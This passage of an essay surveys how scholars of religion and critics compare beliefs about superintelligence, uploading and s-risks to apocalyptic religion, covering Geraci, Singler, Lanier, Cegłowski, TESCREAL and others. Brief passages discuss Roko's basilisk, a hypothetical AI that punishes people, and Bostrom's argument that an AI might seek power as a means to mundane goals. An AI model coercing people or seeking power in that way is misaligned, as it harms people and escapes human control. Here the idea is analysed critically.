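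Some people reply that the numbers are so large that even a small chance of digital suffering matters. Someone who thinks it 10 per cent likely that programs can feel would reduce an estimate of 10²⁵ victims only to 10²⁴. This argument is uncomfortably like Pascal's wager. People who dismiss simulated hells because they think programs cannot feel should also dismiss simulated heavens, and should not count 10³⁸ digital lives as a reason to settle space.

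Tomasik's concern about wild animals does not depend on the answer, since the animals would be biological. But he thought they mattered less in the long run, because making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years and he expected digital minds much sooner.

### How much happiness makes up for torture

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about what to do. Let *H* be the amount of happiness someone expects in the future, *S* the amount of suffering, and *e* the number of units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. By this measure, helping humanity to survive makes things better only if

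*H*/*S* > *e*.

A classical utilitarian gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, and so sets *e* at 1. If the future holds 100 times as much happiness as suffering, a classical utilitarian would consider survival well worth having, but someone who sets *e* at 1,000 would consider that future worse than no future at all.

Sotala and Gloor list several reasons for a high *e*. One is that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, while creating a miserable one harms that person. Another is that no amount of fun for some people could justify the torture of others. Some Buddhists and Epicureans go further and regard happiness as the absence of suffering. On that view, adding a happy person to an empty universe makes it no better. Critics answer that anyone who counts only suffering must prefer an empty universe to one with billions of wonderful lives and a single headache.

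Few people accept that conclusion, but thinking s-risks are worth preventing doesn't require it. A classical utilitarian also counts 10²⁵ miserable beings as a terrible loss. People disagree about what to give up to prevent it. Someone with a low *e* may accept a small risk of hell for a much better chance of survival, while someone with a high *e* will not.

Tomasik firmly supports reducing suffering, but he did not want others who share that goal to try to stop humanity from settling space. He thought they would almost certainly fail, and would make enemies of the people who end up in charge. He proposed a bargain in which they would let others settle the galaxy in return for real precautions against spreading suffering there.

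## What scholars of religion found among AI believers, 2008 to 2026

As a graduate student, Robert Geraci planned a dissertation on religion, science and art, and needed to choose a science. He recalls picking robotics because everybody likes robots, in *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a Hunger for Wholeness podcast interview. He then found roboticists writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead, and he thought their books were the most religious things he had read.

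Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new world, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. Geraci found all three in popular books about AI, especially those of Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made Moravec's ideas famous.

### Scripture and popular science

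Among ancient texts, Geraci read Paul's letters, the Book of Revelation and Jewish works such as 1 Enoch, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. In these texts, evil powers make good people suffer, but God is about to defeat those powers and set up a kingdom without evil, following a plan fixed in advance. Human beings are too sinful to live there as they are, so as part of the plan God will give them glorious, angelic bodies.

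Geraci's main modern sources were Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) matches them to the older texts. People in these books suffer because they learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about dying. The new world is cyberspace, which spreads as machines turn the universe into one huge computer. The new bodies are robots at first, and later only simulations. Evolution replaces God's plan, helped by what Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially.

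Even the order of events in Revelation resembles that in some visions of AI. In Revelation, Christ's followers reign with him for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, compare this with the belief that technology will create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

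The match depends partly on which elements one counts. Geraci's three elements leave out the judgment in Revelation, in which the dead answer for what they did. Moravec's future has no such judgment. Nobody in it is wicked, and those who get eaten have only failed to keep up. Moravec also traces suffering to neurons, whereas the ancient writers blamed oppressors. Not all of Geraci's modern authors want to leave their bodies. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep theirs and add computers to their brains.

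Geraci also makes a historical claim, that people hold these hopes because Jewish and Christian apocalypticism pervades Western culture. Similarity alone can't establish this, because people may want to escape death without being influenced by Revelation. The wording of Moravec's *Robot* is better evidence. Geraci points out that the book is full of biblical allusions although Moravec was not a Christian, and thinks Moravec used them on purpose. He never got to ask Moravec, who turned down his emailed request for a conversation, saying he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. Geraci recalls the exchange in a post for CenSAMM, a centre in Bedford that studies apocalyptic movements.

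His other evidence comes from Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist sculpture. The roboticist Masahiro Mori later wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, though he said no one could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. These robots became part of the existing sacred order and did not threaten to end it. The contrast with the United States suggests that local religion affects what people hope for from machines, but the two countries differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

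### Heaven in Second Life

Geraci expanded the article into a book, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He interviewed roboticists and AI researchers for it and spent several years in Second Life, an online world whose users create virtual bodies and build whatever they like. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he says his wife, also a scholar of religion, joined first, went looking for churches and found them. Christians were building churches and landscapes from Narnia, and transhumanists science-fiction cities.

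Second Life has no goal, and many newcomers left because they couldn't work out what they were supposed to do. Those who stayed had to give the place a purpose themselves. Geraci reports that residents adopted Moravec and Kurzweil's outlook, which gave meaning to what they did there, and that many already wanted to live in Second Life, or somewhere like it, forever.

Geraci also saw people try to found a religion. According to *Book Review* (Prisco, 2010), by a transhumanist whose essays Geraci quotes, Geraci attended a seminar on transhumanism and religion in Second Life in 2007. In June 2008 he watched the launch of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which proposed a new religion based on science and wanted to make mind uploading possible. One founder, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, was a programme director at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research.

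This fieldwork shows that some people besides a few writers took the ideas to heart. It can't show how many, because Geraci spent much of his time where transhumanists gathered. He later asked players of World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game, about living on in the game, including some players who had no interest in transhumanism. One sceptic admitted that the idea was attractive, and another might have been tempted if the system could be trusted. Even among transhumanists, the group most likely to want it, only 51 per cent of those surveyed found the idea of uploading into such a game appealing.

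The ideas were also less prominent among engineers than one might expect. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's claims before. Geraci's survey of robot enthusiasts, which a hobby website helped to publicise, found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the relevant books, though they did not necessarily believe what they read. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, which most of its contributors thought was very far off or impossible.

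Geraci takes the existence of that report as a sign of influence, and he finds other signs in politics. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on nanotechnology. But many supporters of nanotechnology wanted better materials and were not seeking immortality, so it is hard to say how much the apocalyptic promises contributed to the increase.

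### What counts as a religion

Geraci calls transhumanism a religious movement, using the historian David Chidester's definition that people do religious work when they settle what it means to be human by comparison with what is above and below us. Transhumanism easily meets this definition, but a debate about whether apes should have rights might meet it too. Chidester also uses the term "authentic fakes" for movements that are fraudulent as religions but still give people meaning and a community, and Geraci counts Apocalyptic AI among them.

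Prisco, unlike many transhumanists, did not mind the label. When he joined the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s, he thought he had found a powerful new religion. He was later glad he hadn't said so there, because the others would probably have thrown him off. He did object to Geraci's claim that these writers divide the world into valuable minds and worthless bodies. Prisco regards the body as a good machine and thinks engineers will build better ones.

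His objection has some force, because the pattern view of identity doesn't require a soul, only that the same pattern can exist in different materials. But someone who would discard a body to save the pattern still ranks the pattern above the body, and Geraci's comparison may not require more than that.

The computing lecturer Syed Mustafa Ali (2019) argued that Geraci had overlooked race and colonialism, and he connected talk of existential risk with what he calls "White Crisis". In their introduction to the collection that contained Ali's criticism, Geraci and Robinson praised the criticism as a "powerful remonstrance". Geraci had by then begun to study science and religion in India, where scientists told him that the two had little to do with each other and then described religious rituals in their laboratories. He concedes that a scholar of religion may tend to see religion in everything.

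### A millennial wing

James Hughes, who had founded a transhumanist institute with Bostrom, denied in a 2012 article that the whole movement was waiting for the end of the world. The World Transhumanist Association, which European transhumanists organised in the late 1990s, was more academic than the Extropians and wanted to bring its ideas into ordinary scientific debate. Hughes called the Singularitarians, who expected machines to transform everything soon, a "millennialist spinoff sect". Most of them expected this before 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists agreed.

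According to Hughes, most Singularitarians expected that they and other well-connected technical people would be among the lucky ones to merge with superintelligence. He compared this to the Rapture, in which many evangelical Protestants expect Christ to carry believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. He called Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute "messianic" because it planned to build one machine to save humanity from the others. Hughes belonged to the movement's left wing, which had recently lost control of the association's board to libertarians and Singularitarians, so he was not a neutral observer.

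He also quoted a defence from Wikipedia that he guessed a Singularitarian had written. In this defence, the singularity differs from the Rapture because human beings cause it, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, insiders get no special privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. This describes Yudkowsky's plans better than Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil thinks the trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions whatever anyone did. Roko's AI does take revenge, but on believers who keep their money rather than on unbelievers.

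Some transhumanists welcome the comparison. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the movement's largest groups, believe God may keep his promises through technology. In 2006 the association published a list of parallels between the singularity and the Millennium, the age of peace that Mormons expect. Both bring sudden change, new kinds of bodies and indefinitely long lives, and human work may help bring about both. The document also suggests that resurrection could be a rite people perform for one another.

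If the Singularitarians resembled other apocalyptic groups, one might expect more of them to have acted drastically. Hughes wondered why people who thought AI might destroy humanity had done little more than donate a few dollars to research. He suggested this was because they had not grown up with guns, had not served in the military and rarely lived near people who agreed with them. A simpler explanation is that many of them thought research was the way to help.

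### Hope at a conference, despair on a forum

Beth Singler used the term "implicit religion", which the Anglican priest and scholar Edward Bailey had developed for secular commitments that serve some of the functions of religion. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2017), she examined how the basilisk draws on older religious arguments and how people treat the singularity as a being that wants things. She was interested in the contrast between these habits and the open atheism of the community, whose members made fun of "Goddists".

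Some LessWrong readers had noticed the resemblance themselves. Several recognised Pascal's wager in Roko's basilisk, and some said they had been taught the same idea as children in Sunday school.

In 2019 Singler published a comparison of a hopeful group and a despairing one. The hopeful group was a philosophical society that held a two-day conference at an old British university. She names neither the society nor the university, but she mentions that the Go champion Lee Sedol was losing to the program AlphaGo at the time, which dates the conference to March 2016. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but only about 60 seemed active. Most attendees were young white men studying philosophy or technical subjects, and on the first day men outnumbered women by four to one.

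The society wanted to find one rule from which all other ethical decisions would follow. A speaker whom Singler calls E told the audience that they had a duty to phase out suffering, and that technology could make people happier from birth. Somebody brought up Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas really happy people would be more active and want to explore. He urged the young academics to do more than write journal articles.

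Singler joined a discussion group for newcomers, although she already knew the ideas well. She suggested that the society's search for an ultimate "good" sounded rather like talk about God, which the others strongly denied. She still thought they were drawing on religious language, perhaps without realising it, and that anxiety about the present lay behind their hope.

The despairing group was LessWrong, which she observed online, mostly by reading without taking part. Her main example was the basilisk. To explain the fear it caused, she adapted the anthropologist Mary Douglas's definition of dirt as "matter out of place", such as soil on a dining table. Singler proposed that AI frightens people as "mind out of place", because they sense a mind where they do not expect one. The basilisk is an extreme case, since its mind does not exist yet but already seems to be making threats.

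Singler chose these two cases because they illustrate hope and despair, so they can't show how common either is. They are still useful as examples of what people at such a conference say when asked about God. She could also question people there in a way she could not on a forum where she mostly read.

The despair in particular looks less typical of LessWrong than Singler's account suggests. She relies heavily on Yudkowsky's claim that the post had harmed some readers, and describes the forum as an example of people who might work to create the being that threatens them, although Roko wanted nobody to build it. She used the 2016 LessWrong survey for members' ages and religious views, but didn't report its questions about the basilisk. Few respondents said that the argument was simply correct, or that they were still worrying about it.

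### What believers tell surveys

In that survey, 84.2 per cent of the people who answered the question about religion said they held no religious views. Only 29.9 per cent came from families without a religion, so most had probably grown up around one and left it. In surveys of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, roughly four in five or more have called themselves atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

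Transhumanists are a little more mixed in their religious views. Hughes reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members. Two-thirds described themselves as atheist, agnostic or something similar. The rest claimed some kind of religion or spirituality, including Christianity (8 per cent) and Buddhism (4 per cent). More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention or grace.

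None of this refutes Singler, because implicit religion does not require anyone to feel religious. But that makes the idea hard to test. Nothing transhumanists say can count against it if one who says "yes, this is my religion" supports it and one who indignantly says no is drawing on religion unconsciously.

In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues examined whether the people most troubled by death are also the keenest on uploading, in four studies with 952 participants. They told people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. People who were more anxious about death tended to approve of this more, as one would expect if uploading met a need that religion also meets. But people who knew more science fiction also approved more, perhaps because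 the idea was familiar. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less, which neither explanation would lead us to expect.

### From promises to prophets

Some recent studies focus on the people who make predictions about AI. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as a millenarian project, one that looks forward to a coming age of salvation. Millenarian groups have flourished in times of stress by promising a solution from outside. Singler and Watts observe that human-level AI always seems to be in the future, and when asked whether AI will save or destroy us, they answer "Probably neither". The parallel with delayed prophecy is weaker than it looks. Believers often set a new date when Christ fails to return on time, but AI researchers have reached many of their goals, such as beating the world chess champion,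 and then decided that these took less intelligence than they had thought.

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, call leading figures in the AI industry "a new breed of prophets". They read these people's books, interviews and social media posts as biblical scholars read scripture, and find in them an unspoken memory of ancient Jewish apocalyptic writing. This method shows what a text resembles much better than it shows what its author believes, since an executive might alternate between promises and warnings out of conviction or to raise money.

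Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, argues that people who prophesy destruction by AI also promise salvation, so their fear disguises a faith in technology. That was true of Yudkowsky in 2004, when he thought a machine might kill everyone or end ageing, depending on how well its programmers did their job. Johnson's argument applies less well to people who want nobody to build such a machine.

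Singler's recent work covers religions as well as atheists. Her textbook *Religion and AI* (2024) sorts religious responses to AI into rejection, adoption and adaptation, and has a chapter on new religious movements devoted to AI. In *Thanks to AI, God fits right in your pocket* (2026), she writes that chatbots can set off religious experiences and help new movements to form, whether or not anyone intends it. These experiences don't depend on a singularity. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler call for a wider range of religious and scholarly perspectives. This would help the field, which has mostly compared AI with Christianity.

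### How well each picture fits

Christianity still provides the most convenient checklist. The table applies its parts to five pictures of the future.

| Part | Tipler's Omega Point | CEV | Roko's basilisk | Suffering risks | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An end of the present world | Present | Partly: new background rules, but people carry on | Present | Not required | Present |
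| A resurrection | Present, for everyone | Absent from the design | Present, for donors who die too soon | Absent | Absent |
| A judge | Partly: machines improve flawed people | Absent: a human judges the machine | Present | Absent, except where a state punishes criminals | Absent |
| A verdict on each person | Partly: purgatory for some | Absent | Present | Absent, with the same exception | Absent |
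| A heaven | Present | Possible, if people want one | Present, for those it spares | Possible alongside the suffering | Absent |
| A hell | Unlikely, in Tipler's view | Not intended, but not ruled out | Present | Present | Absent |
| A duty now | Weak: life must one day spread through space | Present: build it safely | Present: give everything | Present: prevent it | Present: prevent it |

The basilisk has all seven parts, which helps explain why it reminded readers of Sunday school. The scheme proposed by Tipler, who declared theology a branch of physics, has nearly all of them. CEV has a duty and perhaps a heaven, but its machine doesn't judge anyone. Suffering risks include a hell, usually one whose inhabitants suffer regardless of what they deserve.

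A prediction of plain extinction includes only an end and a duty, as does a warning that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The duty also differs from the Christian one, because Christians prepare for the last day without trying to cancel it, while people who fear extinction want to prevent it. Extinction fits Geraci's three elements even less well, since it offers no new world or new bodies, and people can fear it while feeling at home in their present world and bodies.

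Geraci developed his thesis to explain hopes of living forever, so it doesn't automatically apply to the fear that AI will kill everyone. But the same people often have both the hope and the fear. Someone who expects either extinction or a galaxy full of immortal minds has an outlook much closer to Revelation than someone who expects only extinction, even if both give the same reasons for thinking AI is dangerous.

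## Critics who call belief in superintelligence a religion, 2000 to 2026

Geraci and Singler mostly wanted to understand what people hope for and fear from AI. Other writers have compared AI with religion to argue that believers in superintelligence are wrong or do harm. These critics' favourite phrase, "the rapture of the nerds", comes from a novel.

### Nerds on Jupiter

In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character mocks the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". The statistician Cosma Shalizi put the line in the title of his review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. The phrase began as a gibe at people who looked forward to the singularity, but in the story they were right to expect it. Some of them have uploaded themselves and become superhuman beings on Jupiter, and the heroine wants to destroy them. Robin Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*,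 told the Extropians' mailing list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys".

The novelists Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow titled their 2012 book *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Doctorow says they "nicked" the phrase from Ken MacLeod, in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* on his website, Craphound. Stross had already written *Accelerando*, which *There and Back Again* lists among the novels that make uploading and the singularity seem normal and so encourage people to believe in them.

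Stross himself did not believe in superintelligence. In a 2011 essay on his blog, he argued that people want machines that do as they are told, and have little reason to build one with a mind of its own, which might refuse to work or turn out to have rights. He thought nobody would get to superhuman AI without first building human-level AI. But several companies now say they are trying to build human-level AI, and a machine can outdo people at a task without having a mind of its own.

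In a 2017 talk, Stross added that transhumanists had inherited their ideas from Christianity by way of Fedorov. He may well be right, but Fedorov's follower Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the equation that governs rocket flight, and that equation holds whatever Tsiolkovsky's religious hopes were.

Damien Broderick (2012), who calls the singularity "the Spike", suggested that it might be neither apocalypse nor second coming but "some secular mix of both". He thought nobody could see past it. That makes it a poor match for the Rapture, because Christians who believe in the Rapture expect to meet Christ when it happens.

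### Lanier and the crash that saves humanity

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". Many of the people he was criticising were his friends. The first five beliefs amount to the view that people are patterns of information, that their inner experience hardly matters, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that faster computers will bring better software. The sixth is an eschatology in which computers take control of matter and life around 2020, and being human becomes impossible or unrecognisable.

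His main argument against the sixth belief is that somebody would first have to write a program capable of designing a computer's successor, and Lanier saw no sign that anyone could. Hardware was improving exponentially, but programs were getting slower and more bloated. His laptop ten years earlier had indexed all his files in an hour, while his new, far more powerful one needed a whole night. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. If the number of steps grows with the square of the data, ten times as much data needs a hundred times as much computing. Programs are also brittle, so a small fault stops them altogether, and Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as the robots were about to consume it.

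He also doubted that software would solve this problem by evolving. In every example he knew, things that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to turn into owls.

Ray Kurzweil replied to Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, agreeing that subjective experience is real and important. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that software does improve, though more slowly than hardware. Lanier was right that nothing of the kind would happen in 2020, but his view of software has held up less well. Engineers now train large neural networks on examples instead of writing out every rule, and a language model usually handles a misspelled request that would have stopped a program in 2000. As Lanier said of computers in general, these systems still go wrong for reasons nobody can fully explain.

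His argument about harm, which does not depend on any of this, was that people who believe in intelligent machines put up with bad ones and make themselves stupider to suit them. He gave the example of Americans borrowing money they did not need because credit-rating programs favoured borrowers. He also objected that believing technology has its own destiny, a belief he compared to Marxism, lets people avoid responsibility for what they build. That objection applies better to Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky, who was about to argue in *Creating Friendly AI* that a machine's behaviour would depend on its designers.

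Lanier attacked visions of both paradise and doom, but his chief target was the authority of technologists who claimed to have the key to every other subject. One of these technologists, an Extropian editor, summed up the manifesto in Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"* as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded". Lanier had once described the editor's own extropianism to him as "contaminated by compassion and humility". Lanier also admitted that his refusal to extend to computers the empathy he owed to people finally came down to his "particular faith".

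### Cats, emus and the end of the world

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the talk *Superintelligence* (2016) in Zagreb and published it on his site, Idle Words. Boing Boing recommended it again in June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

Cegłowski starts in 1945, when physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the physicists calculated whether the reaction would spread. They found that it would not, and could trust the answer because they understood the physics. Cegłowski thinks our understanding of the mind is more like alchemy. But if nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, that is a reason to be careful as well as to doubt confident predictions of disaster.

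He lists six premises behind the fear of superintelligence:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. They arise from ordinary physics.
3. Much cleverer minds than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still become much faster.
5. An artificial mind would work and learn at a computer's pace.
6. It would want to improve itself, again and again.

He mostly accepts the first four. Against the fifth, he says that even brilliant people start life as helpless babies and need years of contact with the world. He adds that an AI would at first have only humans to learn from, and humans are slow. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could become superhuman in a weekend, as one does in his story about a joke-telling robot, but a weaker reason to expect it to take decades, because an AI can learn from text that people have already written, and engineers can copy a trained system without training each copy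 from scratch.

He argues against the sixth by describing a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. His point is that intelligence does not make anyone ambitious. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could accept this, since they worry about a machine that somebody has already given a goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and companies have no interest in selling an AI that does no work.

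Cegłowski also doubts that a very clever machine would get its way. He notes that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to cull emus in 1932, the birds scattered and mostly escaped. But people do get cats to the vet, and hunters and settlers without machine guns had wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island by the 1830s.

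One of his arguments supports the people he criticizes. He says people can't build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a flawless moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself, especially if they get only one try. Yudkowsky has said much the same for years, and concludes that nobody should build the machine.

### Visitors in robes

In the second half of his talk, Cegłowski recommends judging AI risk by what belief in it does to people, rather than by whether the arguments are sound. He asks his audience to imagine people in robes coming to the door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, you can't refute them. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so he says you should still conclude that they belong to a cult.

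He calls the belief "Religion 2.0". Its God is all-powerful and all-knowing, and atheists can accept this God because they expect to build it themselves. He counts four ways in which the belief offers immortality: medicine that stops ageing, brain scans, reconstruction from other people's memories, and backups kept by whoever runs our simulation. The cause is also urgent and needs money. He thinks the belief makes clever people self-important, so that they neglect the poor of California for the sake of trillions of imaginary beings and treat others as minor characters in a video game, while their industry builds a system of surveillance. According to the synopsis that Tim Boucher reposted, such fantasies distract programmers from "problems in this life".

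Cegłowski's own example is evidence against judging by appearances. In 1945, the physicists at Los Alamos were living in a remote compound and discussing the end of the world, and a visitor who judged them by that would have dismissed the atomic bomb.

He also says that anyone who accepts AI risk has to accept nanotechnology, resurrection and the settlement of the galaxy, but a person can fear extinction without believing in any of them. The fear also doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous population. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, counting only people alive today. Someone may think 10 per cent is far too high, but that is a disagreement about AI, and the second half of the talk was meant to avoid arguments of that kind.

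His social criticism is stronger, though he offers anecdotes rather than evidence of how common the behaviour is. Yudkowsky had conceded something similar in a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*. He argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, drifts towards cultishness unless it keeps working to prevent it, much as a refrigerator warms up when the motor stops. On this view, a group can become cultish even if its beliefs are true, its aim is noble and its members are clever. But the argument leaves the group to judge its own cultishness, and Yudkowsky's outburst at Roko three years later suggests that efforts to prevent it sometimes failed.

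### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more historical argument. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for seven movements that they treat as one. They set out their case in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits |
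| Extropianism | Technology can bring indefinite life and growth, preferably without much government |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity would be good, and people should help to bring it about |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, and should apply this to very large questions |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
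| Longtermism | Improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, and that transhumanism is at the centre. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was also a eugenicist. In their account, the later movements kept the eugenicists' wish to improve the human stock and habit of ranking people by intelligence. The movements then promised a utopia through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. They say this promise now drives companies to build systems that have no defined purpose, that nobody can test properly, and that harm people in the meantime. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for particular tasks instead.

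A shared ancestor proves little by itself. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who founded much of modern statistics, and people who reject eugenics still use their methods. The claim that the attitudes have survived is more serious. Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points to an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and said that the email had never accurately represented his views, but Grba objects that he did not withdraw the central claim. Grba also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. The paper does list this, but adds that evolution is too slow for it to matter before other developments make it irrelevant.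 This evidence about one influential man doesn't show what the other members of seven movements think, or whether AI is dangerous.

According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres left evangelical Christianity, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later left transhumanism too. Torres compares the singularity to the Rapture, visions of AI catastrophe to the last judgment, and the freezing of corpses to the resurrection.

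The usual complaint about the bundle is that it groups people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone building superintelligence, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants them to leave AI companies alone. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that the two sides don't expect the same technology. Andreessen compares AI to the internet, but many of Brennan's friends think it could kill everyone, or house them all as immortals around the sun. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the acronym "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

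Torres replies that this is a family quarrel, since both sides want humanity to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies, and they differ over when it will be safe to start. Brennan partly agrees, and compares the two sides to different kinds of Lutheran, who annoy each other more than anyone else does. But a disagreement over timing matters a great deal if one side thinks that starting now will kill everyone. Historians may find the bundle useful for tracing who influenced whom, but knowing that both sides belong to it is little help to a legislator deciding whether to stop a training run.

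Torres also thinks that the movement would cause human extinction even if all went well, because its utopia belongs to our digital successors. Brennan finds it absurd to call Yudkowsky pro-extinction, since he is among the most "anti-death people" Brennan has met. Their disagreement is partly about the pattern view of identity, which holds that an upload with Brennan's memories and personality would be Brennan. Uploading everyone would end no lives if that view is right, but would kill 8 billion people if it is wrong.

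### Fear of death and the price of Mars

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, offers a psychological explanation. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, which he adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024), he argues that people invent gods because they fear death and want to feel in control of their fate. He argues that atheists in the technology industry have the same fear, so they produce the same stories, along with prophets to tell them. He criticizes the promise of escape from death and the reverence for those who make it.

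Epstein's main example of damnation is Roko's basilisk, which he calls "AI hell" and ranks as a larger community of believers than an actual church devoted to AI. It is a poor example, because few respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey thought the argument simply correct. Epstein also says that believers need to convert the whole world, but converting people would only have exposed them to Roko's threat.

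Fear of death may explain why people hope for uploading, but it explains less well why anyone would believe that AI is about to kill them and their children. Epstein could answer that a terrifying story still comforts people who help decide how it ends, but by that standard almost any belief about the future would count as a comfort.

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), is more interested in whether the promises are physically possible. He points out that Mars, for example, has almost no air and too much radiation, and would be a terrible refuge even after a catastrophe on Earth. He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to a technical one, makes money for its believers and offers them freedom from ordinary limits. He criticizes both the promised paradise and the billionaires who promote it.

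Growth cannot continue for ever either. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, people would need the sun's entire output in about 1,000 years, and a second sun some 23 years after that. This is a strong objection to anyone who literally expects endless growth, but a very good future does not require it. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simultaneous minds, for example, assumed a fixed number of stars. An AI could also be dangerous on Earth without reaching Mars.

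Grba, an artist and researcher, covers all three targets. He thinks utopias and extinction scenarios both rest on guesses and make AI companies look wise and important. A company that warns of a terrible danger can also argue that only large, responsible firms like itself should have a licence to work on it. He suggests, following another critic, that replacing "superintelligence" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" usually leaves the meaning unchanged.

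That applies to some speeches by executives, but not to Bostrom's estimates of operations per second, because nobody makes such calculations for miracles. Grba also says that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would come about, but *Superintelligence* has a chapter on five possible routes. He also objects that a program would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's claim was that a program might seek power as a means to some other purpose, even a mundane one.

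Grba is more persuasive about probability. The arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check a forecast of it against a record of similar events. Multiplying a guess by a huge number then gives a result that looks more exact than it is. This objection applies equally to confident optimism, and also to Grba's own verdict that speculation about AI is "utterly frivolous", which itself depends on a forecast.

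Sam Kahn, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, focuses on paradise as a sales pitch. Elon Musk, who sells cars, rockets and AI, has predicted that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn compares him to a preacher who says that the millennium is coming and passes round the collection plate. The warning to customers is fair, because a seller's interest is a good reason to want better evidence than his word. Kahn also claims that Bostrom's 2003 paper launched a religion by arguing that we probably live in a simulation, but Bostrom did not draw that conclusion.

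### Who has the right to try

Some recent critics care less about what believers think than about the power they have. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, accuses OpenAI of negligence in a hacking test that its staff regarded as a step towards superintelligence. He compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto a motorway, hoping one will get through without crashing. He suspects the staff excused the risk because they thought they were "summoning a digital God", though he allows they may also have wanted to impress investors.

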